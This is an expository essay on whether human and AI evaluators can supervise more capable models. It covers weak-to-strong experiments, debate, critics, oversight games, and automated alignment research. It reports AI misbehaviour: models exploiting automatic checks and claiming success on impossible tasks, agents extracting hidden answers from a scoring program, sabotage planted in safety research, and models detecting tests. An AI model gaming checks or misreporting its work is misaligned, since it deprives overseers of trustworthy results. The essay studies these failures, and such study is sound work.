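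These figures don't show which model is more honest, because a model can exploit an automatic check without giving a false report to the person reading it, and vice versa. Both companies have released newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may behave differently. Most ordinary tasks have a solution, so the rates in everyday use are probably much lower. Bowkis and colleagues treat the impossible tasks as the extreme end of a pattern in which such behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder.

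A developer who gives a model an impossible task knows that a report of success is false. A customer who asks an equally capable model to fix a bug usually doesn't know whether a fix exists, and may recognise a false report only when the program fails.

This partly supports the claim that failures cluster where people can't judge. Training on a weak test can produce cheating that the test doesn't detect. But these developers could recognise the cheating well enough to count it, and they still released the models. Seeing the fault made a repair possible, but evidently the repair wasn't easy or urgent enough to finish first.

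### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, which gave mathematicians far more to check than usual. The manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

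When a model attempts many problems and solves few, even a small false positive rate matters. As an invented example, suppose a model solves 400 of 4,000 problems and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the others. A reviewer who accepts 95% of the right proofs and 2% of the wrong ones will accept 380 right proofs and 72 wrong ones, so about 16% of the accepted proofs will be wrong. A real model often admits that it has failed, but a formal check is still very useful for a large release because its false positive rate is near zero.

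A sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, and OpenAI withdrew all three. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others. Together these are 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4%, counting only problems found within days. Infobae says that outside experts detected the sign error, whereas Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit. Fakti.bg also reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results were released without full verification.

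Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Mathematicians have to check these by reading the manuscripts, which some have found very hard. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it at once. The quality varies, though, and another mathematician told the press that the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones did.

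Some readers have put off checking correctness. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the 372 families to extract new techniques and left their validity for later study. This is a sensible way to find useful ideas, but it means a mathematician can read a paper closely without verifying it.

AI checkers can help, though they also miss errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checker called OSVerify found a substantial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, after the company's internal review had missed them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. In another case, three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with a repaired proof, but OSVerify then found an error that broke it. The researchers were reporting on their own tool and don't give a false-alarm rate, so these cases don't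 show how reliable it is.

Authors who use AI have had to decide what to do with results that nobody has finished checking. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) presents a proof developed with GPT-5.6 Sol and audited by several AI agents. Its author treats the agents' agreement as a reason to check further, calls the paper preliminary, and says that nobody has rederived every long argument by hand.

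### Reviewing code

Programmers have the same problem when a model writes code faster than they can read it, even if the code is no harder to understand than code written by people. Suppose a team's model proposes 40 changes a day and each takes half an hour to review properly, for a total of 20 hours. If two programmers can spare four hours each, they can either review 16 changes properly and leave 24 unread, or spend 12 minutes on each of the 40.

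Automatic tests save some of this time, but the model may have written the tests as well. A test that repeats a misunderstanding in the program will pass, and reading the test takes time too. Most software projects also lack a short formal statement of everything the program should do, so a programmer can't read just 0.3% of the text and leave the rest to a checker. AI critics can help people find bugs, but programmers also have to judge how far to trust the critics.

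### Reading what models do

In late 2025 Hubinger thought people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. He meant judging whether a transcript contains bad behaviour, which is often easier than judging whether a long proof is correct. For example, a programmer who doesn't know how to solve a problem can still see that a program prints memorised answers.

People can no longer directly review the whole record of the largest mathematical projects. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures of some ten thousand agents, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion tokens of output for the Navier-Stokes effort. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to read all that output. Hubinger had allowed for some help from models with long transcripts, but at this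 scale people can read only a tiny sample, and something other than a person has to choose most of what they read.

The second part of Hubinger's claim, that models weren't doing anything fundamentally beyond human understanding, has held up better. Experts confirmed specific mistakes in the preprints. The difficulties mathematicians describe come largely from bad writing, missing explanations and the number of papers, and OpenAI had people edit at least one manuscript to make it readable. It is still unknown whether experts could follow all of the results with enough time, because nobody has yet tried with most of them.

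His statement therefore still seems right for a single program or a single step of a proof, but not for everything a model produces in these fields. People increasingly use a model to find the passage they should read. When Bastounis and colleagues suspected that one lemma in the Navier-Stokes paper didn't match its Lean code, they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies. The model pointed to the extra derivative in three minutes and 24 seconds, and they could then compare the two passages themselves.

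## Experiments with evaluators weaker than the model

Researchers have deliberately used weak evaluators to test early whether RLHF will become less effective once models exceed their evaluators. They have done this in ways such as using a much smaller model as the evaluator or hiding information from people who would otherwise judge well. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can measure how many of the evaluator's mistakes end up in the trained model.

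### Learning from a weak model's labels

In the best-known of these experiments, a small model took the place of the human rater. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned small models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on correct answers to a task and had them label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. To measure how well the larger model could do with perfect supervision, they fine-tuned a copy of it on correct answers.

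Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares three accuracies on test questions:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time. The strong model reaches 75% accuracy when trained on the supervisor's labels, and would reach 90% if trained on correct answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 50%. A strong model that copied its supervisor perfectly would stay at 60% and have a PGR of zero. Even with a PGR of 50%, the model in this example is wrong on 25% of questions, compared with 10% if it were trained on correct answers.

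Burns and colleagues found that the PGR was almost always positive, though it varied a great deal between tasks. It would always be near zero if a model could learn no better judgement than its labels contain.

| Task | What counted as right | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of the best extra method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | The datasets' answers | Over 20%, and often above 50% for the largest models | Nearly 80% for the widest gap |
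| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels on |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | People's choices between answers | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points higher |

The researchers attribute the good results to pretraining, in which the strong model had already learned most of what the task requires, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do. Pretraining may also explain why InstructGPT could follow kinds of instructions that raters had rarely judged.

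The reward-modelling task is closest to RLHF, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They list why results differed between tasks as an open question. Part of the reason may be that this task measured rater approval rather than true quality. A strong model can use its own knowledge to tell that an answer is false, but it can't tell in the same way how much a group of raters likes long answers. The experiment therefore shows that the strong model learned little from weak labels about people's choices, which may differ from how much it learned about good answers.

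PGR can also credit the weak supervisor for things the strong model could do without it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures improvement from the strong model's accuracy before any training on the task. If the strong model in the example already answered 70% of questions correctly when simply asked, the weak labels raised its accuracy only from 70% to 75%, when it could have reached 90%, so they recovered 25% of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this problem on seven of their language tasks, where the largest models often did about as well with five examples in the prompt as with fine-tuning.

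### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited data and training, the strong model would learn to predict the weak labels exactly, and the PGR would fall to zero. In practice it learns the task faster than it learns the supervisor's mistakes. In reward modelling with a wide gap between the models, the strong model's accuracy rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have added about 5 points to the PGR on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. But finding the peak requires the correct answers, which developers would not have when supervising a model more capable than they are.

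The researchers got their best language results by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the strong model for being confident in its own prediction, even when the weak label differs. In effect, the training target becomes a mixture of the two. For example, if the weak label is "false" with a weight of 0.4 and the model predicts "true" with a weight of 0.6, training pushes the model towards "true". With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, this method raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It can also strengthen the model's own errors, and it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the strong model was not much larger than its supervisor.

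Larger models copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues doubt that this would hold for human supervisors. Their strong models had never trained on the mistakes of small language models, whereas any model trained on human writing has encountered many human mistakes and can probably predict them well. If so, a superhuman model could imitate its raters' answers more easily than the models in the experiment could imitate their supervisors' answers.

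The test questions may also have been too familiar. Simple science questions, for example, probably appear in some form in GPT-4's pretraining data with good answers beside them, but nobody has written down the answers that only a superhuman system could find. The researchers tested this concern in one case by having AlexNet, an older image classifier, label pictures for a stronger image model that had learned without labels. The stronger model still became much more accurate than AlexNet.

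### Easy problems and hard tests

People who can't label hard problems can often label easy ones correctly. If training on the easy ones also teaches a model to solve the hard ones, raters don't need to judge everything the model does. The optimists Cotra describes expect honesty to generalize from easy problems to hard ones.

Hase and colleagues tested the idea on questions from school science to college mathematics, with models of up to about 70 billion parameters. They trained or prompted each model with easy questions, such as those from high school, and tested it on hard ones, such as those from college. This usually achieved 70–100% of the gain from training or prompting with hard questions. Easy questions can be the better choice, because people label them more cheaply and with fewer mistakes. The researchers cite evidence that people with doctorates, or studying for them, get up to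 40% of some physics problems wrong.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less hopeful result by letting models define what is hard. They collected the answers of thousands of language models to six sets of questions and fitted a formula from educational testing:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has about an 88% chance. The researchers sorted the questions in each set into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, where the trained model sometimes did worse than before training.

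School grade, question length and experts' ratings, which reflect difficulty for people, mostly correlated weakly with the new measure of difficulty for models, and some correlated negatively. A college question may therefore be no harder for a model than a high-school question, in which case Hase and colleagues' models faced a smaller increase in difficulty than it seems. This is partly good news for supervision, because the questions that people can't label are the ones that are hard for people, and those may not be hard for the model. But easy training data may not be enough for questions that are hard for both.

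Researchers can also use easy problems to train a model to judge solutions instead of producing them. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) divided competition mathematics problems into easy ones (levels 1 to 3) and hard ones (levels 4 and 5). They trained reward models on only the easy problems, mostly to predict whether each step of a solution is right. This skill has a good chance of carrying over to hard problems, because the steps in a long solution to a hard problem may be no harder than those in a short solution.

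Training on easy problems did carry over to hard ones. A 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem, and using the reward model's scores to decide between them solved 52.5% of a test set covering all five difficulty levels. Simple majority votes among 256 solutions from models of that size, also trained on easy problems, were right 43–46% of the time. Roughly 55% of the problems are hard, so a model could reach 52.5% by solving every easy problem and only about 13% of the hard ones. However, Sun and colleagues report that the reward models helped especially with the hard problems.

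### Automated researchers on the same problem

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents work on the weak-label problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues). The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people had preferred, much like the reward modelling task on which the OpenAI researchers had recovered about 10% of the gap.

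Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97, at a cost Anthropic puts at about $18,000. These results suggest that training a model with a far weaker supervisor can work nearly as well as training it on correct answers.

Several of the agents' methods rely mainly on the strong model and use the weak labels sparingly. One of them, with a PGR of 0.93, first searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that behaves like a judgement of which answer is better. The pattern alone doesn't show which end means "better", so the method picks the direction that agrees with most of the weak labels. Later it rewards the strong model for consistency. An answer that gets an 80% chance of being preferred when it comes first should also get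 80% when it comes second. On this task, consistency was evidently associated with accuracy, although a model can be consistently wrong.

The score of 0.97 probably overestimates what such methods achieve elsewhere. The agents could submit predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked, and some trained many versions of a model and kept the one that happened to score best. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so it needed neither the supervisor nor the strong model's judgement. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks.

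The researchers also tested two of the methods on mathematics and code, where one worked on both and the other only on mathematics. In the only test at the scale of a commercial assistant, they used one method, which had reached 0.78 on the small models, in Anthropic's own training of Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's preferences, so the failure may not be a limit of the method.

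### Helping the evaluator

In the weak-label experiments, the supervisor works alone. Scalable oversight instead gives the evaluator help, usually from AI. In 2021 Cotra proposed a way to test such help, which researchers call sandwiching because the model is more capable than one group of people at some task and less capable than another. For example, lay people might train a model to give medical advice, using any tools they like but no help from doctors. Doctors then judge the result. If it is as good as a model trained by doctors, the tools have made up for the lay people's lack of medical expertise.

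In a simple experiment reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people exam questions outside their expertise and questions about long passages that they had too little time to read. Participants could chat with a language model that was often wrong, and the researchers scored their answers against the tests' answer keys. With the model's help, participants did substantially better than they did alone, and also better than the model did alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes. The model had not been trained on these people's approval, which made the task easier than judging a model that had.

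McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the researchers knew what a good critic should find. On code with a model's naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. This is evidence against the claim that raters could judge most outputs, though hundreds of errors could be a small share of a very large dataset.

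The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 programs have a bug, and a critic flags 16 of those along with 24 of the 80 sound ones. A programmer then has 40 warnings to check instead of 100 programs to read, but only 16 of the warnings are correct. The critic helps if judging a warning is easier than finding the bug. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

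*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate using questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. The judge could not see the story, but software confirmed which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. AI judges did so 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one.

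These judges had as little information as the reward model that rewarded persuasive guesses in the 2024 reading experiment. But in a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the sentence that contradicts a false argument. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, whereas they become less accurate when a single model argues more persuasively for an answer it has chosen. However, the experiment guaranteed that one debater had the right answer. The judges also lacked information rather than skill, and a quotation can supply missing information more easily than expertise in a subject like advanced physics.

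How quickly such help fails as the gap widens depends on the task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, had models of different strengths play four games in which a weaker overseer tries to control or catch a stronger opponent. They measured strength in Elo points, the system used to rank chess players, where a lead of 400 means odds of about 10 to 1. From the results they estimated the chance of successful oversight across a gap of 400 points in general ability, with models of intermediate strength overseeing one another in a chain if that helps:

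| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

A longer chain makes each gap smaller but adds places where oversight can fail. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. The percentages come from particular games and are not forecasts for real systems. But unlike most of the experiments above, these games had an opponent trying to defeat the overseer, and the overseer usually lost in three of the four.

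### Errors that an AI judge misses

Developers increasingly use models as evaluators, so it matters whether a model can detect faults that it would not have fixed by itself. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to plant errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. In one example, Gemini removed the condition from a command that deletes a site's inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. A model then revised each answer, once on its own and once with a simulated user's comment explaining how to correct it.

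The comments raised the share of errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the share that a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fixed from 42.7% to 77.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged pairs of revisions in which only the one written with the comment had removed the error. It chose the corrected answer 80.9% of the time when Qwen3-8B had written both revisions, but only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had.

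Cases that Gemini 3 Flash could not fix alone are presumably harder, and its revisions may also have been more polished. To hold the writer constant, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs written by Qwen3-8B. It was right on 87.7% of the queries where it could remove the error without a comment and 72.2% of those where it needed one. This 15.5-point difference is probably real, although the second group contains at most 205 queries, so its figure has a standard error of at least three points.

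This fits evaluator advantage, since the less capable judge did worse. Qwen3-8B chose the corrected answer only 67.6% of the time when judging its own pairs, about 13 points below the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results also suggest preference bias. The revisions made without comments contained more changes of style, and the researchers think the judge was drawn to these and overlooked the remaining error. When they showed a judge the original answer beside the damaged one, with almost nothing else changed, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. A judge may therefore miss an error among other differences even if it can spot that error when little else has changed.

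The test is somewhat artificial, because a model planted the errors, wrote the users' comments and decided whether each revision had removed the error. Human annotators agreed well with those decisions (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The researchers also tried real conversations, where the judge picked the revision that addressed the user's complaint only 34–54% of the time. These lower figures are weak evidence, because the annotators agreed much less with the decisions in that test (a kappa of 0.24).

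People would not easily have done better than the judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried having people compare the revisions and found it too difficult, because the answers were long and covered many subjects. They think users' feedback may contain information that models lack, because the judges often failed to recognise the corrections that came from it.

### Tasks without clear answers

Almost all of these experiments use questions with an agreed answer, because otherwise nobody could measure the evaluator's accuracy. But much of the work people may want from stronger models, such as choosing between two research plans, is fuzzy, meaning it has no clear criteria for success and experts may reasonably disagree about it.

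Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his team at Anthropic focused its scalable oversight work on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 but made little progress on them. The team doesn't know why, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning. A critic or debater helps by supplying reasons, so it won't improve answers on a task where careful thought doesn't.

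If Leike is right, the problem may be the test tasks rather than the methods. People agree most easily on labels for fuzzy tasks that can be judged on a quick impression, such as rating the tone of a letter. Labels for tasks that need long thought are scarce or disputed, like the psychiatrists' scores for replies about suicide. So neither the successes on tasks with answer keys nor this failure is strong evidence about whether evaluators with help can judge work that needs long thought.

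### Whether the results carry over to superior models

Taken at face value, many of these experiments suggest that evaluators don't need to be as capable as the model. A model trained on a supervisor's labels, many of them wrong, made fewer mistakes than the supervisor, and judges who had not read a story usually found the right answer with help. These results weaken the simplest form of the forecast, that a model can't become better than the judgements it learns from.

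One objection is that in each case somebody knew the right answers. This is harmless when researchers use the answers only to measure the result, but it matters more when they use them to choose the method. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until later. Anthropic's agents chose their methods by the score itself. A developer with a truly superior model could not calculate a PGR, because nobody would know how well the model could do with perfect supervision. The extra reward for confidence helps when the gap is wide and hurts when it is narrow, and without correct answers the developer would have trouble telling which case applied.

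Another objection is that the strong models had mostly not learned to exploit their judges. Burns and colleagues collected the weak labels before training and did not study the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF, so their strong models could not affect which mistakes the supervisor made. In RLHF, the model can affect those mistakes because it writes the outputs that the evaluator judges. Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers, independently for each answer. If a model tries 100 different bad answers to a question it can't solve, the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and reinforcement learning then makes that answer more common. An evaluator may therefore be accurate enough to label a dataset but not to provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

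Experiments that did include this step have had mixed results. When the 2024 programming model was trained against two easy tests, people approved of more of its programs, but no more of them were correct. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model against a reward model that had learned only from easy problems. The trained model's accuracy reached 34.0% on the full range of problems, higher than that of models trained on the answers to both easy and hard problems. Both evaluators were weak, but the reward model checked every step of a solution, while the programming evaluator checked only what its two tests covered. A model trained against the two tests had many ways to gain approval without becoming more accurate, and one trained against the reward model apparently had fewer.

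## Alignment research done by AI

Questions in alignment research often have no known answer, unlike those in most experiments with weak evaluators. AI companies already give much of this research to their own models. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude now writes almost all of his team's research code and does most of the transcript reading.

In one common plan, each generation of models would work out how to make the next one safe, and people would check the results. If they approved a mistaken conclusion, they might release a dangerous model in the belief that it was safe.

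### How approved research could be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail even if no model is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. They imagine that each round of research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the next model isn't scheming. The research and the assessment could both look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor models notice.

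They expect such errors because alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks, and people's judgement on some of them is systematically wrong. People do judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a bus, even though they can't easily define what makes something look like one. Judging what an experiment shows about a model's honesty is much harder. Researchers can't safely give a very capable model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to decide how much a good result on a substitute shows about the real model.

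Scientists have often made bad judgements of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that many 19th-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists dropped the idea because they could keep testing it. Being wrong in the meantime did little harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the same institute, suggests that alignment may lack this kind of feedback. A company that wants a model to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then with real money, and learn from each result. The equivalent test in alignment would be to release a misaligned model far more capable than people and see what damage it did. Clark reports in *Import AI 461*, a newsletter on AI research, that researchers from the institute's alignment team have helped found a non-profit called Sequent. Its founders think AI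 companies' experiments are unlikely to give anyone confidence before such a model exists.

The assessment can also be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten papers test the model, and each gets a reassuring result that is three times as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one. If the papers' uncertainties are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 236,000. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would produce the same reassuring results as an honest one. Allowing for that possibility, the chance of scheming is about 2.4%, more than 5,000 times higher, and another hundred papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

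Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI, because copies of one model share their training and may produce far more papers than people can compare. A developer could ask a model to pick out the few papers that matter most, but would then depend on that model's judgement.

### Why reviewers might miss more of the errors

Training on reviewers' approval should remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the others. In an earlier example, half of 200 flaws were easy to see and half were hard, and repairs left 10 easy ones and 90 hard ones. If the same reviewers looked again, with the same chances of spotting each kind (90% and 10%), they would find 18% of the remaining flaws, down from 50% the first time. The work has improved because it has half as many flaws, but a review that finds nothing is now weaker evidence that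 nothing is wrong.

Models may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test can tell that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check for it, though anyone could fix it once they noticed. Solutions for very capable models may also depend on arguments that people cannot follow, and reviewers then could not find a mistake however carefully they looked.

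These reasons call for different responses. A developer can hire more reviewers if the problem is volume, and keep a list of odd mistakes to check for, but neither helps with an argument that nobody understands. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether people currently miss more errors in AI research than in human research. They make a plausible case that people will, and much of that case depends on how developers train their research agents.

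### Whether people can read the research

Leike agrees that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, but he thinks developers can aim for an easier goal than aligning a superintelligence. They only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He expects that people can read and understand its work, because alignment research is their own field. In many areas they can also measure progress, for example with the performance gap recovered or automatic audits. Where models lack good research judgement, they could try many ideas, and people could have them replicate the most interesting results many times.

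A reader commenting on Leike's post challenges the last remedy. The reader argues that people can trust science because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake. If one copy gives away a test by naming its file "scheming_test.py", ten replications may well do the same. Replication, like a majority vote, removes only the errors that aren't shared. The reader adds that the whole project involves small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can isolate the fuzzy part and inspect only that.

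People may also stop reading work that they could understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They think the volume of AI output could overwhelm reviewers long before any of it is beyond experts' understanding. They propose an oral examination in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) adds that better automatic checking gives people less reason to keep up their own skill at checking research. Its evidence comes from medicine and aviation, and it offers AI research only as a possible application.

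Expert reviewers can miss errors even in papers they read. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a paper, and 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors. A safety team should do better, since peer reviewers often have little time and no stake in the result, but working in its own field is less reassuring than it seems.

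Some of the difficulty in judging AI-produced research comes from missing information. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test in which audits were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% of the time with records of the work as well. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, because the test set was balanced between sound and faulty research. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues found that even with full records, AI help and 90 minutes, people missed most of the flaws planted in safety research, though several audits together found more flaws than a single audit did.

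AI reviewers have similar strengths and gaps. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A safety assessment could have the same kind of fault if nobody had run a test it needed. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the figures don't show how much work people would need to do to check the errors the systems reported.

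### Supervising a slightly stronger successor

Hubinger expects direct review of transcripts to become unreliable once models act in ways too complex for people to follow. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the AI safety group Redwood Research, has left the field because he thinks current methods will be enough. In a reply to Hubinger's essay, he argued that people won't have to supervise alone, because an aligned model can monitor and help train the next model, which is only slightly more capable. For most of its training, the new model is less capable than its supervisor, so developers can give it good values early. Garriga-Alonso compares this to mathematical induction, which proves every case by proving the first one and showing that each case implies the next.

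Hubinger called this the main hope, but said that Anthropic still relied heavily on people reviewing outputs directly. He also argued that progress is exponential, so the gap between a model and its successor will keep growing, which would make each step in the chain harder than the one before.

Whether the gap is growing depends on how one measures it. Suppose four successive models can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours respectively. The difference between successive models grows from 1 hour to 4 hours, but each model can handle tasks twice as long as its predecessor can. Another participant in the discussion argued that this looks more like a constant gap. For each pair of successive models, if the newer one has a 50% chance of completing a task, the older one has a 50% chance of completing each half and therefore a 25% chance of completing both.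 The participant also pointed out that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, had been rising in a straight line.

Hubinger answered that people can't always split a task in this way, and may not be able to when the task is supervising a smarter system. He also cited the exponential growth in AI revenue as a sign of how quickly models are taking on new work, though he admitted that this is hard to translate into the difficulty of oversight. None of these units measures oversight directly. The games between weaker overseers and stronger opponents came closer, but their results depended heavily on the game.

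The two sides also disagree about the experiment in which people chatted with an often mistaken model and did better than either the people or the model could alone. Garriga-Alonso took this as good evidence for the step from one model to the next. A critic replied that the people and the model were good at different things, and that people would have little to add to a model that was better than them at everything. Garriga-Alonso said the people are the ones who need help, and they did improve. The critic agreed this was more impressive, but suspected that the model had learned from its training data how human experts answer questions; that data contains no answers from superhuman experts.

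Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected. He still thinks that "once the models are qualitatively very superhuman, lots of stuff starts breaking down". His view is compatible with Garriga-Alonso's for the next few models, since a chain of supervision could work for several steps and then fail.

Contrary to both Hubinger and Leike, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) claims that models have arguably already passed the level at which human supervision is reliable, and that alignment has kept improving because models can monitor other models. If so, AI evaluators have already taken over part of the human evaluators' role without the predicted decline. In the post, this hope depends on models not scheming or colluding. Part of the disagreement may be about whether reliable supervision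 requires people to read everything.

### Research judged by people who knew the question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used unusually well-qualified judges to grade research done by AI agents. The research questions came from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each question. One of the researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's version.

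Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done almost all the engineering without help, but they ran small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data and drew conclusions their results didn't support. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". In alignment research, an agent would make the same mistake if it ran a few tests for deception, found nothing, and concluded that the model was honest.

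Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better. The agents had judged the evidence badly. Bowkis and colleagues describe this kind of failure going unnoticed, but these reviewers, who had spent months on the same questions, noticed it. Most reviewers know much less about a paper's subject, and when NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

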